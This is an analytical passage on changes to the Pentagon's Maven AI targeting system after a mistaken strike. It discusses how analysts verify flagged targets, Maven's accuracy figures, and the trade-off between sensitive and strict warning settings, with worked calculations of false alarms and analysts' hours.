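US Central Command has since worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven system. The fullest public account is Bloomberg's, summarised in September in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and planners follow stricter procedures for refreshing targets before a strike.

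The order of the checks seems to have changed as well. Under the earlier practice Semafor describes, a reviewer who noticed something odd could request a computer-vision comparison of satellite images of the site. The software therefore checked for changes only where a person was already suspicious, and nothing in the Minab entry would have raised suspicion. If the software now runs first and a person investigates what it finds, the checks are more likely to catch an outdated label.

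But Maven can't correct the official intelligence databases. An analyst may learn from a flag that a barracks has become a clinic, while the official entry still lists it as a barracks. Someone who works from that entry in another system may get no warning.

People used to do some of this work. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes earlier improvements in American targeting, including teams that advised on the civilians near a target and the use of several intelligence sources. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were in real time, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. The new software may do part of the same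 job, but nobody has published a comparison.

Central Command also made its changes without publicly explaining what went wrong. Researchers on human control describe a socio-technical feedback loop, in which lessons from a system's use reach the people who can change its software, procedures or user training. That loop was incomplete in July. Leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The dozens of changes show that some lessons reached those people, but outsiders can't tell whether they were the right lessons.

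### Another symbol to trust?

Whether a machine check helps an officer understand a target depends on what it shows her when it finds a problem. If the software only puts a red triangle beside an entry, she has one symbol for a military site and another for doubt about it, but knows no more than before about what is at that address. Holding back because of the triangle would be a safer decision, but she would not understand the target any better.

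Suppose that selecting the triangle opens two dated photographs of the site, and the newer one shows a playground. The software has then led the operator to something she can see for herself, much like the video cameras that Hew contrasts with radar. She could explain to an inquiry why she refused, and she could disagree with the software if the "playground" turned out to be an assault course.

Most entries will have no triangle, and the check is most likely to mislead on these. A missing triangle, like the missing friendly replies on the Gettysburg, has more than one possible explanation. The software may have compared the entry with last week's image and found nothing wrong, or it may have had no recent image for comparison. The display should distinguish these cases, for example by showing "no change, image from 20 February" or "not checked".

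She would also need to know how accurate the check is. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those figures are old and the software has changed a great deal since, but if bad weather still lowers its accuracy even slightly, the absence of a flag is weaker evidence on a cloudy day than on a clear one.

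There is no public evidence yet on whether the changes work. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no public evidence that Maven's AI has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI, but other things changed at the same time, so this doesn't show that the AI caused the increase.

### The cost of warnings

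The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Warnings can prompt them to do so, but each takes time to investigate, and most will be false if most targets are correct. In a hypothetical case, 100 of 10,000 proposed targets are wrong, and an analyst needs half an hour to investigate each flag. Designers can set the software to flag slight inconsistencies or only strong ones.

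| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Correct targets flagged, out of 9,900 | 1,980 | 198 |
| Flags that are right | 4% | 23% |
| Analysts' time | 1,035 hours | 129 hours |

At the pace of the first weeks of the Iran war, 10,000 targets would take about 29 days, so even the sensitive setting would need only four or five analysts working eight-hour shifts, a tiny share of Maven's users. Computing power may be scarcer than analysts' time, since the Pentagon official James Mazol, quoted by Harper, calls secure computing "a huge challenge".

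Attention is harder to supply. With the sensitive setting, an analyst sees 22 false alarms for every real error, and she may start to dismiss flags after a glance. If she wrongly dismisses half of the true warnings, she catches 45 of the 100 errors. If the strict setting keeps her alert enough to dismiss only one true warning in ten, she catches 54, even though the software flags fewer of the errors.

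Commanders' priorities affect this too. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. An analyst whose commander has that aim has a reason to clear flags quickly, whatever the setting.

Armed forces could measure how often analysts dismiss true warnings by adding a few test files to the queue, such as a known school falsely labeled as a military site, and counting how many the analysts approve as targets. The system would have to block any strike order based on a test file.
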